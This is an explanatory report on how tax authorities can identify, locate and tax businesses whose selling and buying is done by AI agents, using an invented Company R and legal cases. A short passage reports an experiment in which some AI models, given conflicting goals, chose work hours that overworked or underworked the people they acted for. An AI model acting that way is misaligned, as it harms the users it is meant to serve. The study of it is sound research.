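# Taxing Business Done by AI Agents: Tracing Income, Value Added and Residence Across Borders

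## What a tax authority needs to know, and what AI agents change

Countries tax cross-border business mainly by taxing the seller's profit and the buyer's spending. To do either, they need to know who the people and companies involved are and where they are. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. It can now look for customers, agree a price and make a payment, often in a country where its operator has no staff or office. The tax authority there still needs the same information, but software has taken the place of a salesperson or shopper.

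A tax authority needs to answer six questions. Who earned the income? Where is that person or company resident, meaning which country may tax it as one of its own? Does another country have a close enough connection with the business (called nexus) to tax it too? If so, how much of the profit belongs there? For taxes on consumption, where did the customer consume the goods or service? And what evidence proves these answers? Without that evidence, the authority may be unable to collect any tax, even if its other answers are right.

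### The rules that already exist

A country usually taxes its residents on what they earn anywhere in the world. A translator who lives in Portugal and works for clients in Canada owes Portuguese tax on the Canadian fees. Companies also have a residence, which, depending on the country, is where the company is registered or where its managers run it.

A country can also tax income that arises inside its borders, whoever earns it. This is called source taxation. If the translator lets out a flat in Spain, Spain taxes the rent.

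Portugal and Spain now both claim tax on the same rent. A tax treaty, an agreement between two governments, settles which of them may tax first and requires the other to give relief, for instance by subtracting the Spanish tax from the Portuguese bill. The country where a flat stands may tax the rent first, but the country of source usually gets much less when the income is business profit.

Under the treaties, a country may tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a permanent establishment (PE) there, which means a fixed place of business or a dependent agent who acts for it. *Taxing Cross-Border Services*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Hebous, Crowley and colleagues (2026), traces the idea to 1928, when physical presence was a fair sign that a company took a real part in a market. A baker who posts cakes across the border owes the neighbouring country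 no tax on her profit, but if she opens a shop there, the shop's profit becomes taxable. A representative who regularly signs contracts for her in that country can also create a PE, which raises the question of whether software that agrees contracts could do the same.

Related companies can move profit by changing what they charge each other. Suppose a coffee roaster owns a café company abroad and sells it beans. If the roaster doubles the price, profit moves from the café's country to the roaster's, even though the beans are the same. The arm's-length principle requires the two to use the price that independent companies would accept. Beans have a market price, but many services and intangible assets have no comparable price, as Hebous and colleagues point out, and this leaves room to shift profit.

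Sellers collect value-added tax (VAT) at each stage of supply, and businesses get credit for the VAT on their own purchases, so the tax is meant to fall on the final consumer. VAT on digital services is generally due in the customer's country (the destination). When a consumer in Italy downloads a novel from a Canadian online shop, the shop owes Italian VAT even if it has no PE in Italy and makes a loss. If the customer is a business, a reverse charge commonly applies, so the customer accounts for the VAT instead of the foreign seller.

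### Who takes part in an agent transaction

An agent transaction has up to six parties, though one company may play several of these roles. The user is the person the agent acts for. The deployer runs the agent for its own business. The developer trains the underlying AI model and sells access to it. A server host supplies the computers, a merchant sells the goods or service, and a payment provider moves the money.

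Muse, a personal agent that Meta released in the United States on 8 September 2026, is a good example of how AI agents work. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine, an isolated computer in the cloud. It can open a browser, fill in forms and negotiate, and it keeps working after the user closes the app, but it asks the user before making a purchase. A second agent on the same machine, Sentinel, checks whatever Muse sends to the internet.

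According to Stripe, the payments company behind the checkout, Muse pays with the shopper's saved payment method at the more than one million businesses that accept Stripe's Link service. For other businesses, Link issues a single-use virtual card that works only for the approved purchase. In both cases, the shopper approves the total in the chat, and Muse never has access to the underlying payment details.

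Meta offers Muse in a free tier and by subscription at $20 or $100 a month (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*). It also plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). The table sets out the whole transaction. Its entries for the server host and the payment provider's fee describe how such businesses normally work.

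| Party | In a Muse purchase | What it sees | What it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The shopper | The total before approval, and a log of everything the agent did | The goods, in return for the price and any subscription |
| Deployer | Meta, which runs Muse as a service | The agent's work, unless encryption hides it | Subscriptions and, later, a fee from the merchant |
| Developer | Meta again, which built the model, Muse Spark | Use of the model | Nothing separate here; an outside developer would charge for use |
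| Server host | The operator of the machines on which Muse runs | Who rents the capacity, and how much | Payment for capacity, whatever the agent buys |
| Merchant | The shop | The order, the delivery details and a means of payment | The price, less fees |
| Payment provider | Stripe, through Link | The real card, the merchant and the total | A processing fee |

So a single $200 purchase can produce income for three or four companies, possibly in as many countries, and the sale itself may also be taxed. Information about the purchase is just as scattered. Stripe can tell who paid whom, but a $200 card payment doesn't show whether the buyer wanted a printer for the office or for the children. Meta may also lose some of what it can see today, because it has announced a confidential version for late 2026 in which only the user holds the encryption key and Meta has no access to the machine.

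Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse in its first six weeks. A quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200, and Osmonbekov adds that Meta had to ask Stripe to raise credit limits in the first week. The figures don't include total spending, but as a rough guess, if each of those people had made one $200 purchase, they would have spent $2 billion.

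That is tiny compared with ordinary retail. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that the American retailers' federation forecast more than $1 trillion of sales for the 2026 holiday season. AI assistants accounted for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic, although visits through AI had grown almost fivefold in the year to early 2026. The agents also make many mistakes. Visa sent 22 of them on 15 shopping trips each for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion.

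### Three cases that people confuse

Talk of "AI agents doing business" runs together three situations that a tax authority has to keep apart.

In the simplest case, a known company uses an agent as a tool, much as it uses a website, and whatever the agent earns or spends belongs to the company's accounts. Fortune (2026) gives an example from Mastercard: a coffee shop that wants to advertise authorises an agent to buy the services it needs. Meta's *The Future Is for Everyone* (2026) introduced a version of Muse for small businesses. OpenAI lists finding sales leads among the jobs of its agents, called dots. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, dots went on general sale worldwide on 2 December 2026.

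Companies already use agents like this for parts of their work, but letting agents handle more of the spending is still largely a plan. When Visa and OpenAI connected their systems in June 2026, they said the set-up could "eventually" cover business invoices and coding agents that buy their own computing power, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026).

In the second situation, an agent buys goods for a consumer. The consumer is the customer, and the company that supplies the agent is normally neither buyer nor seller. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* cites the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 of the 50 US states have adopted. Under the Act, an electronic agent can probably make a binding contract for a person without human review, even when the other side is also a program. But the person may cancel if the system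 gave no opportunity to prevent or correct an error, so many providers include a confirmation step.

Supervised buying of this sort is already available, though it is still a small part of the market. Stripe's Link alone serves about 200 agents (Konrad 2026, *Data*). ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, but OpenAI at first limited its payment service to American subscribers on the Pro plan (OpenAI 2026, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*). The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves each purchase with a check such as a fingerprint scan. Each approval leaves a record of what the user allowed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*). OpenAI takes no cut for now. It expects that users will later hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time. Such full delegation is mostly still to come, and some large sellers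 are resisting even supervised buying. Amazon stops ChatGPT's agents from buying on its platform, and United Airlines said it would block agents from booking tickets.

In the third situation, an agent earns and spends money but nobody can identify its owner. This too has mostly yet to happen. Muse and ChatGPT Wallet, by contrast, tie every purchase to a person's own means of payment.

A single sale can involve more than one of these. Meta wants its users' agents to deal directly with businesses' agents, and it is working on a common standard for that with partners including Walmart. The consumer's agent would then buy from the company's agent, but the consumer would still be the customer and the company the seller.

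### The case of Company R

An invented company makes the tax questions easier to follow. Company R, based in Country R, uses an agent to sell bookkeeping services to customers in Country M. The agent finds the customers, agrees the terms and arranges payment. Company R has no staff and no office in Country M. Its year looks like this:

| Item | Where | Millions a year |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to businesses, before VAT | Country M | 30 |
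| Sales to consumers, before VAT | Country M | 10 |
| Payment to the developer of the AI model | Country D | −12 |
| Payment for servers | Country S | −4 |
| Company R's own staff | Country R | −4 |
| Profit | Disputed | 20 |

Country R taxes company profits at 10%, and Country M taxes them at 25%. VAT in Country M is 20%.

This is the simplest of the three situations, a known company using a tool, although the agent probably does more of the selling than most agents did in late 2026. Four countries still have an interest in the money. Country R can tax Company R as a resident. Country M, which has all the customers and the higher rate, wants to tax some of the 20 million. The developer in Country D earns the 12 million, and a host in Country S earns the 4 million for servers. VAT is separate because it depends on the 40 million of sales, not on the profit. The split between 30 and 10 million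 matters for VAT because authorities collect it differently from business customers and from consumers.

### Old problems and new ones

Firms have sold advertising, software and consulting into countries where they have no presence for years, so much of the difficulty with Company R has nothing to do with AI. This trade has grown fast. Services made up 27.2% of world trade in 2024, the highest share since 2005, according to Hebous and colleagues, and cross-border services trade came to 16% of world GDP. Nobody measures digital services directly, so Hebous and colleagues use as a proxy the services that a seller could deliver digitally. In high-income countries, these rose from roughly 5% to nearly 11% of GDP over about two decades. World imports of computer services multiplied by 5.4 between 2005 and 2023, compared with 3.8 for business services as a whole.

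The growth has been strongest in the sectors that least need an office near the customer, and much of it runs through a few places. Seven jurisdictions supplied about 21% of recorded imports of digital services in 2005 and nearly 29% in 2023. Hebous and colleagues chose these seven because so little of the value of their IT exports arises at home, so the finding is how much trade passes through them, not how little activity takes place there. Many of these deals are also between related companies, which accounted for 54% of American exports of digitally deliverable services and 49% of imports in 2023. The lack of market prices does the most harm in such deals.

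Standard trade data have long combined sales to businesses with sales to consumers, so Company R's sales of 30 and 10 would appear as a single figure of 40.

The agent's autonomy hardly changes Country M's position. If clerks and salespeople in Country R did the same work by telephone and email, Company R would still have no office in Country M, customers would still use the service there, and VAT would still be due on the same sales. A tax authority that cannot tax the profit from the agent's work today could not have taxed it if clerks had done the work.

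The agent does reduce the amount of human work involved. Clerks' wages in Country R would have absorbed much of the revenue. With the agent, the largest cost is the 12 million that goes to Country D, and the profit is five times the wage bill in Country R. With so few people involved, it is hard to assign that profit according to where people did the work. Geale and Varrasso (2026), in *AI and tax*, written for the Australian law firm MinterEllison, see the same difficulty in the rules on PEs, transfer pricing and residence, which governments designed around human decision-makers. They imagine a server in the United States that manages customers and sets prices for an Australian firm, and ask where the profit should be taxed. They grant that part of this debate is old, but think that how much of the value servers now add is new.

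Geale and Varrasso's point about residence is more speculative. Australian law can treat a foreign company as resident if its central management and control is in Australia, and they expect some high-level decisions to move to AI, which would make it hard to find where control is exercised. Company R's case doesn't require such a shift, because an agent can sell bookkeeping while human directors decide the strategy.

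Agents also make it cheaper to become a cross-border business. Bloomberg Tax's *AI-Juiced Cross-Border Services Business Boom Raises Tax Issues* (2025) pointed to live translation and chatbots, which let a firm find and serve clients anywhere with a phone or internet connection. For buyers, PYMNTS's *Meta Adds PayPal to Muse AI Assistant for Global Checkout* (2026) reported a partnership that would let Muse users check out at PayPal merchants worldwide. The kinds of tax claim stay the same, but Country M may face thousands of small foreign sellers where it used to face a few dozen large ones, and pursuing each of them costs money.

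AI agents could improve or weaken the evidence available to a tax authority. An inspector can interview a clerk about who approved a discount and where the customer was. A log of an agent's actions, such as the one Muse keeps, may be a far better record than a clerk's memory, but Country M can use it only if someone has kept it and can be made to hand it over.

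## Identifying the taxpayer and where it is resident

Before Country M can claim any of the 20 million, it has to establish whose profit it is. This is easy for Company R, harder when several businesses share an agent's revenue, and much harder when nobody admits to owning the agent.

### Whose income is it?

An inspector can learn much about who the taxpayer is by asking who made the contract with the customer, who controls the account that receives the money, who may keep the money, and who bears the loss if the business fails. In this case, the answer to all four questions is Company R. The customers agreed to its terms, the 40 million goes into its bank account, it may spend or distribute whatever is left, and it still owes the developer and the server host if sales collapse.

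An AI agent can't itself be the taxpayer. A tax bill is a debt, and a debtor has to be able to own property, receive a demand and defend a lawsuit. Software can't do these things in its own name, because the law doesn't treat it as a person. The law professor Shawn Bayern quotes a standard restatement of American agency law, under which programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" (Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*). An agent is therefore legally a tool, like a cash register. It can't be a taxpayer under American income tax either, since even the most advanced model is neither an individual nor a separate business entity, according to an abstract in TaxProf Blog's *Harpaz Presents Artificial Intelligence And Taxpayer Entity At Case Western* (2025). For taxes on sales, Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence Goes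 Shopping, Creates Tax Challenges* concludes that the company operating the agent may have to collect the tax.

Sharing revenue complicates this only slightly. Suppose the developer in Country D takes 30% of Company R's sales instead of a flat 12 million, which comes to the same amount in a normal year. If sales halve to 20 million, the developer gets 6 million, so it bears part of the loss. But Company R still makes the contracts and has to pay for staff and servers however much it sells. The developer's share is the price of an input, which is income for the developer and a cost for Company R.

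The answer changes if the developer signs up the customers itself and pays Company R to supervise the work. The 40 million is then the developer's revenue, and Company R's revenue is only its fee. If the two instead run the business together and split the profits and losses, many countries would treat them as partners and tax each on its share. Leaving aside the developer's own costs, they would have 32 million to divide (40 million less servers and staff), and their agreement would normally decide how much each reports.

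A user can be the taxpayer too. If someone gives a personal agent 5,000 to buy and resell used cameras, the profit is hers, because her money is at risk and she keeps the gains. The company that supplies the agent earns only its subscription or commission. Sometimes the four answers conflict, as when the account is in the user's name but the supplier can empty it at will. The right to the proceeds usually matters most in such cases, since a nominee can sign a contract or hold an account for someone else.

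### Where is the company resident?

Now that Country M has identified Company R as the taxpayer, it needs to determine which country may tax Company R as a resident. Countries use several tests for residence, all older than AI agents.

The simplest test of residence treats a company as resident in the country under whose law it is incorporated. The United States uses only this test for companies. Replacing every employee with software does not change where the company is resident. The test's weakness is that founders can choose the country, and if their business has no staff or premises, they can choose almost any.

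Britain, Australia and some other countries also ask where a company's central management and control is. The classic case is *De Beers v Howe* (1906). De Beers was a South African company with diamond mines at Kimberley, but the directors who really controlled it met in London, so the House of Lords held that it was resident in Britain. Running the mines didn't count, because the test concerns top-level decisions, such as which business to be in and how to finance it. By the same logic, Company R's agent can set the price of every bookkeeping job without affecting residence, so long as people in Country R decide which markets it enters and how much it may spend.

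Many treaties, and some national laws, refer instead to the place of effective management, which is where people actually make the key commercial decisions for the business as a whole. This test often leads to the same country, but it gives more weight to senior executives and less to the board. In a heavily automated company, software may have replaced most of those executives. The decisions left to people would include the agent's goals and spending limits, so the place of effective management is probably wherever the people who set them work, even if they are engineers rather than executives.

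Two countries can both claim the same company as a tax resident. Suppose Company R's only director moves to Country M and runs it from there. Country R still claims the company because it is incorporated there, and would charge 2 million in tax on its profit of 20 million. Country M claims it because its central management and control is now in M, and would charge 5 million. If both taxed the whole profit without relief, the company would owe 7 million.

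A treaty between them would contain a tie-breaker. Many older treaties use the place of effective management, so the company would be resident in Country M. Under the OECD's model treaty as revised in 2017, the two tax authorities try to agree on where the company is resident, taking into account effective management, incorporation and any other relevant factors. If they fail, the company can lose the treaty's protection. The older rule may give no clear answer for a company run largely by software.

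### When directors only ratify

The agent might also start to make the big decisions, such as entering a new country or borrowing 10 million, with the directors approving what it proposes. Courts have faced this problem with human advisers, and their answers apply quite well to agents.

In *Wood v Holden* (2006), accountants in Britain planned a transaction and the managing director of a Dutch company signed the documents. The Court of Appeal held that the company wasn't resident in Britain, because the director had taken advice but had still made the decision. In *Laerstate* (2009), a British tribunal held that a director needs at least the minimum information required to make a real decision. In *Bywater Investments* (2016), the High Court of Australia held that companies with directors abroad were resident in Australia, because the directors carried out the decisions of an accountant in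 Sydney.

A board may follow software's recommendations and still make the decision itself, provided it reads the agent's forecast, asks about the risks and sometimes refuses. A director who approves 400 of the agent's proposals in an hour, at nine seconds each, is not making decisions. The approval log would probably be better evidence of this than the minutes of a human board meeting are.

If the directors didn't make the decisions, a court can look for the person who did, as it did in *Bywater*, where it found a man in Sydney. Company R's agent may have an engineer who writes its instructions or a shareholder who can replace it, and a court would probably look for control there. If there is nobody like that, central management and control has no obvious location, and incorporation would be the only test that still worked. The location of the servers is a poor substitute, because a host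 can move the software to another country overnight without anyone making a decision about the business.

Such a company would be an extreme case, and company law makes it hard to set up openly. For example, Fagan (2026) points out in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* that every director of a Delaware corporation must be a natural person. This gives the tax authority somebody to question, though a human name on the register doesn't prove that a human is in charge.

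### Zero-person companies and VAT

VAT has its own rules on where a business is located. A 2026 Bloomberg Tax analysis, summarised by the tax news site VATupdate, applied the EU's rules to "zero-person companies", which AI agents run without staff. It found that the rules can still work, but only if the authorities can identify a person, such as a director or founder, to establish who is responsible and where the business is located.

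The rules locate a business through the people who run or own it. A business is established where it carries out its central administration, and in doubtful cases the place where it takes its essential decisions prevails. Hasselman, in *EU*, explains that a brass plate and a letterbox are not enough. If a business has no establishment, the rules turn to the owner's permanent address or usual residence. Bloomberg Government's *Why Location Matters for Borderless Workers and Value-Added Tax* describes this fallback for people who work while moving between countries. If the founder of a zero-person company lives in Lisbon and can still change what the agent does, the company is most naturally placed in Portugal, but if there is no founder, neither rule identifies a country.

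A business can also have a fixed establishment, roughly a branch for VAT purposes, in another country. Rented cloud servers are unlikely to be one. EU law requires a sufficient degree of permanence and a suitable structure of human and technical resources, as the law firm Kancelaria Skarbiec's *Fixed Establishment for VAT Purposes* sets out, and servers supply only the technical part. In *Berkholz* (1985), the EU's Court of Justice considered a German company's gaming machines on ferries to Denmark, which resemble a server running an agent much more than a branch office does. It held that the machines could not be a fixed establishment without the permanent presence of people as well as equipment. In *Titanium* (2021), it applied the same reasoning to a building in Vienna that a Jersey company rented out without any staff of its own.

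The opposite result is also arguable, because the law asks for a *suitable* structure, and servers alone may be suitable if a business needs no people. This reading fits modern businesses better but is hard to reconcile with *Berkholz*. The EU's VAT Expert Group already complained of growing legal uncertainty in its *VEG Opinion on Fixed Establishments* (2022), and speakers at a Brussels conference expected more court cases as companies manage more of their facilities remotely (Bloomberg Tax's *Automation Complicates Interpretation of EU Fixed Establishment Rule* (2024)).

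Switzerland takes a broader view. According to VATupdate (2026), servers there can be a VAT establishment if they are central to a company's core business. Country S might treat the servers that Company R rents for 4 million as an establishment under the Swiss approach, but probably wouldn't under the EU approach. Income tax treaties have a separate test for servers.

VAT is still due on sales to consumers in Country M, but Country M has to find somebody who will register and pay it.

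### Agents that nobody owns

A zero-person company normally has at least a founder or an entry in a company register. The economist Tyler Cowen (2023), in *We're putting chatbots to work; that ought to be taxed*, imagines agents with neither. He asks why anyone would go on owning an AI and paying tax when they could give the agent its instructions, disclaim it and still benefit from its work without a tax bill. The owner could instead sell the agent to a shell company, or let it create further agents that nobody claims. The owner might also deduct the original investment as a business expense. Cowen worries that untaxed agents would undercut taxed human workers and that people would release too many of them, but he expects the problem to be small in the short run.

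The four questions about income deal with part of this. If someone renounces an agent but still gives it orders and collects its earnings, she controls the account and keeps the proceeds, so a tax authority can treat the income as hers regardless of the paperwork.

Free services are harder to tax because there is no payment, as when the agent answers its former owner's emails for nothing. But income tax doesn't normally apply to the work that people's own tools do for them, such as a washing machine cleaning their shirts. Cowen's scheme is new in combining these untaxed benefits with a deduction, and a tax authority can usually refuse the deduction if the spending served no taxable business.

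A more serious case is an agent that sells to strangers and keeps the money. In 2014 Bayern described a program that stores backup files for customers, accepts payment in bitcoin and uses the bitcoin to rent more storage. It needs no bank account, so no bank asks for its owner's name. It could also pay people to refill vending machines. Bayern recognised that giving up the profit seems odd, but thought some people would do it for the technical challenge, or because they wanted a service that charged no more than its costs.

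If the program does sell at cost, it makes no profit, and Country M loses no corporate tax (though it may lose VAT). If it builds up a profit that its creator secretly draws on, the creator is evading tax. The hard case is a profit that nobody draws on, at least for now.

Bayern's best-known proposal would let such software act through a company with no owners. An American limited liability company (LLC) can have a single owner, or member, and its operating agreement can hand decisions to software. The member then leaves. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a model statute under which an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, argues that the operating agreement can override this rule. New York's rule allows 180 days or whatever other period the agreement provides. The company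 could own property, make contracts and sue without having any members. Because American states generally respect each other's company law, only one state would need to allow this arrangement.

All this rests on a reading of the statutes, and Fagan is unsure whether such a company could lawfully continue beyond the grace period. Bayern expects courts to have trouble stopping it. A person who sells a house to an LLC never needs to see its operating agreement, so the question may not arise until much later, and then it isn't clear who could object. Bayern also argues that a ban on companies with no members would achieve little, because one cooperative person with no real power could serve as the member. This last point is the most convincing, and it matters for tax because companies with one passive member are already legal and will probably be far more common than companies with none.

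A zero-member LLC is also much easier to tax than anonymous software. It has a name, and state laws typically require it to keep an address and an agent who accepts legal papers. It has a residence under the incorporation test, even though it has no human management to locate. By default, American federal tax law treats an LLC with one owner as part of that owner and an LLC with several as a partnership, but it has no category for an LLC with none. Congress could fill this gap by treating zero-member LLCs as corporations.

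Fagan, a law professor in Houston, would instead use old rules of property law to give every agent an owner, who would then owe the tax. Where the agent's origin is known, Fagan relies on accession, the rule that gives a calf to the owner of the cow. In one example, a company called Parent has an AI system that looks for gaps between existing patents. Parent tells the system to make a profit, and without further instructions the system sets up a new business, Orphan, which sells medical software based on what it has found. Cowen would regard Orphan as ownerless, but Fagan would give it to Parent because it depends entirely on what Parent created. Parent would also have less reason to invest in such systems if it could lose what they produce. On this view, if Company R's agent launched a payroll service without instructions, the income would belong to Company R.

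Accession can also help when nobody knows who made the agent. If the software sits on a server that only one firm uses, Fagan would treat that firm as the owner. On a shared cloud the link is weaker, so Fagan applies first possession, the rule for wild animals. The first person to gain decrypted access and take custody becomes the owner and becomes liable for the tax. Where capture would cost more than the agent is worth, governments or charities could offer a bounty. Fagan sees no benefit in declaring that the government owns unclaimed agents, since somebody would still have to capture them and private parties would have no reason to try.

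### Copied and encrypted software

First possession works for an elk because there is only one of it. When a hunter captures a copy of an agent, other copies can keep serving the same customers and collecting the same money. Fagan treats decrypted access as a convenient test of possession because "one either has control of the code or not", but two hunters might each control a complete working copy. A bounty for each copy would be even worse, since people could release agents in order to catch them.

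Encryption is a bigger obstacle than Fagan allows. Fagan assumes that specialists with enough computing power will decrypt an agent when the reward is high enough, and accepts that legislators would first have to relax the laws against hacking. But nobody can buy enough computing power to break good encryption that has been set up properly. These specialists would have to find a mistake or a stolen key, or read the program from the machine's memory while it runs. Some cloud machines now encrypt their memory too, and Meta's planned confidential version of Muse would shut out even Meta. The host could still switch the machine off, but that would stop only one copy and collect no tax.

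A search would also not be worthwhile for most agents. An ownerless agent with Company R's profit would owe Country M 5 million a year, enough to pay for a serious search. An agent with a profit of 4,000 would owe 1,000, which might not pay for a day of a specialist's time. Cowen fears large numbers of agents, many of which could be small.

Unpaid tax from earlier years creates another problem. If the new owner has to pay it, few people will want to capture an agent that has earned a lot. If the new owner doesn't have to pay it, the creator could let the agent run untaxed for years and then pretend to find it, which would be easy because only the creator has the key.

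The agent's money is a better target than its code because any number of people can hold the same program, while a bitcoin can be spent only once. Bayern suggested that a court could enforce a judgment against ownerless software by entering the system it runs on and seizing its private keys, the secret codes that let it spend its bitcoin. A tax authority could do the same without deciding who owns the program, provided it could trace the wallet and get the keys. Accession is still useful because it requires evidence about the agent's origin but does not require anyone to seize the program. First possession seems workable only for software that exists in one place and that somebody can open.

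### When an agent decides how much someone works

Even when a tax authority knows whose income it is taxing, an AI agent can make it harder to judge how high the tax should be. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) studies people who do the work themselves but leave some of the choices about it to AI. For example, a delivery driver might let an app accept shifts for her. The authority can see what she earned, but not whether she would have chosen those hours herself.

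This matters because the standard theory of income tax assumes that people choose for themselves. Suppose the driver earns 20 an hour and pays 25% tax, so she keeps 15. She will stop working when the rest and free time she would lose by working another hour are worth 15 to her. At that point, working slightly less makes her neither better nor worse off. If a small tax rise leads her to drop an hour, economists can ignore how losing that hour affects her and count only the higher tax she pays on the rest of her income and the change in revenue.

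An agent may stop booking hours at a different point. If it favours the delivery company, it might book an hour that costs her 18, so she loses 3 by working it because she keeps only 15 after tax. A tax rise that made the agent drop that hour would do her some good. If the agent is too cautious, it might stop when her last hour costs her only 10, and dropping that hour as well would lose her 5. In both cases, the tax authority sees her income fall by 20 and her tax by 5.

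Zhang and colleagues call this difference the execution wedge. In money terms, it is the share of each extra unit of income that she keeps, minus what it costs her to earn it. For the overworked driver it is 0.75 − 0.90 = −0.15, for the underworked one it is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25, and for a driver who chooses her own hours it is zero. Income is "welfare-opaque" if the government could see identical data from two economies in which the same change in behaviour affects people's welfare differently. Zhang and colleagues prove that this can happen and show that the best tax rate depends on the wedge, with more weight on people whose income responds more to tax. If the government knows only upper and lower limits on the wedge, it can still work out limits on how much good or harm a small tax change would do.

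To see whether AI systems differ in this way, Zhang and colleagues ran five of them through 4,500 trials. Each option showed weekly hours, after-tax income, fatigue, unmet need and an overall score. When the instructions were to serve the worker faithfully, all five systems chose the option with the highest score every time. When the instructions contained conflicting goals, Claude mostly stayed with the best option, GLM mostly chose lower incomes, GPT-mini mostly chose higher ones, and Qwen chose both lower and higher ones. GPT-mini and Qwen made most of their upward changes for people near the bottom of the income range. When the systems got a formula instead of clear scores, they agreed much less with the intended ranking.

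The workers and options were invented, so the experiment can't show how large the wedge is for real drivers, but it suggests that two people with the same abilities and tax rate could end up working different hours because their apps use different models. The driver still owes tax on what she earned, even if her agent overworked her. Zhang and colleagues' result is relevant to what the tax rate should be, and it gives governments a reason to ask what goals such agents have.

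### Should an AI system be a taxpayer?

Some scholars would make the AI system itself the taxpayer. Avi-Yonah, Salama and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for this in *Taxation of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*. They note that courts and legislators gave companies legal rights and duties gradually, because it was convenient to have a single body that could own property, answer for harm and pay tax. They argue that making autonomous AI a legal person would likewise bring it under existing tax law, instead of requiring a new rule for each problem.

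They also want to use the tax to change behaviour. The rate would rise with the harm an AI system does, such as how often it makes false statements about people, and the tax authority would audit the figures. They argue that ordinary corporate tax is a poor tool for this because AI brings in only a small part of the income of a company like Microsoft. Owners would be fully liable for their AI system's actions unless they put it in a separate company with no other assets. The revenue would go to the countries where the users are, since the system itself has no particular location.

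Whether an AI agent would itself be a taxpayer depends largely on which systems count as autonomous. The tax lawyer Lucas de Lima Carvalho, whose definition Avi-Yonah and colleagues adapt, would exclude a system if somebody profits from it, owns its assets and can stop it. Company R does all three, so its agent would remain a tool. Avi-Yonah and colleagues reject that condition because it would exclude every current system, including ChatGPT. They ask instead whether the programmers and the owner can dictate, replicate or predict what the system will do. Company R's agent might well count as autonomous under that test, and Country M would then have a second taxpayer even though the existing one was adequate.

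It would also have to divide the profit between them. Company R could charge its own agent 20 million for a licence and leave it with no profit to tax. If each copy were a separate taxpayer, a thousand copies might each earn too little to owe tax. It would also be hard to collect tax from an agent whose only asset is its own code. IBFD (2025), a tax research organisation, says more generally that defining a robot's taxable income would be highly complex.

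Other scholars object to AI personhood on different grounds. Christina Dimitropoulou, in work that Avi-Yonah and colleagues discuss, argues that creating a legal person just for tax would be more trouble than it is worth. Under treaties, it would also reproduce the present rules, which favour the country of residence. Xavier Oberson would wait to tax AI systems until they have an "electronic ability to pay" of their own. Fagan adds that a taxable AI system could hide income in untraceable agents, just as a human owner can. Cowen, who takes the idea of taxing AI labour seriously, wonders what would happen if Estonia or El Salvador offered to tax it at 5%. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) still includes AI personhood among its options, without recommending any one of them.

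The best parts of Avi-Yonah and colleagues' proposal don't require making AI agents legal persons. A government could set a higher rate for harmful systems, or tax profit where the users are, and send the bill to the company that runs the agent. Personhood would add most where no such company exists, but the tax authority would then have to find the software and its money. The authority might do better to borrow from shipping law, which lets a court seize a ship to secure a debt without first finding its owner or deciding that the ship is a person.

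## Testing for a taxable presence in the customer's country

Company R is resident in Country R, which may tax its whole profit of 20 million. Country M may tax part of that profit only if Company R has enough of a presence there. Most tax treaties, including the one between Countries R and M, follow the Model Tax Convention of the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries. Article 5 of the model defines the required presence, called a permanent establishment (PE), and an inspector in Country M can test for it with a series of questions. Does Company R have a fixed place of business in the country? If so, does it do more than preparatory or auxiliary work there? If it has no such place, does somebody in the country make contracts for it, and is that person an independent business?

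### A place of business

Courts often use the OECD's Commentary on the model to interpret treaties. United Nations (2023) sets out the Commentary's three conditions for a fixed place of business. There must be a place, such as premises or sometimes machinery. The place must be fixed, meaning at a distinct spot with some permanence. The company must also carry on its business through the place, usually by having its staff, or others who depend on the company, work there. In addition, the place must be at the company's disposal. A salesman who visits a customer's office every week doesn't have that office at his disposal, but a company that rents one desk in a shared building does have that desk at its disposal.

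Company R has no such place in Country M. Its agent may update the ledgers on customers' computers all day, but those computers and the offices they are in belong to the customers.

If Company R did rent a room there, whether it counted as a PE would depend on what the room was used for. Storing brochures or gathering market information normally wouldn't make it a PE, because that work is only preparatory or auxiliary, but having staff there correct the agent's bookkeeping would, since customers pay for that work. Under the current model, related companies also can't avoid a PE by splitting one business into pieces that each look minor.

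An employee's home can also be a place of business. OECD (2025) added 21 paragraphs to the Commentary on people who work from home in another country. If someone does less than half of her work for the company at home, the home is generally not a PE. Otherwise, the main question is whether the company has a commercial reason for her to be in that country. The list of main changes in OECD (2025) includes nothing on software or AI agents.

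Suppose one of Company R's engineers moves to Country M to be near her parents and works there four days out of five. If she monitors the agent, which she could do from anywhere, and Company R agreed to the move only to keep her, her home is not a PE. Her home probably is a PE if she also visits customers regularly.

AI agents make a PE less likely for some companies and more likely for others. The OECD's examples of a commercial reason include finding new customers and answering them in real time in another time zone, as a call centre does. An agent can do both from anywhere, so fewer companies will need a person in the customer's country. But the Commentary applies a different test when one individual does all or most of a business's work. Under that test, a consultant who runs her own firm from her home abroad for an extended period has a place of business there. As agents replace staff,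 more firms will consist of a single founder, and a founder who settles in Country M for a year could create a PE there.

### Servers, websites and other machines

If a business has no staff in the country, the inspector can look for machines. The OECD first addressed whether machines can create a PE in a 1999 draft on electronic commerce, which San José State University's *OECD PE* summarises. A website can't be a PE by itself because it isn't tangible property, but a server can be if it stays in one place for long enough. Automated equipment may qualify even if nobody is needed on site to operate it. The OECD's *Revised Draft on the Application of the Permanent Establishment Definition* (2000) settled the text, and the Commentary still contains much the same guidance.

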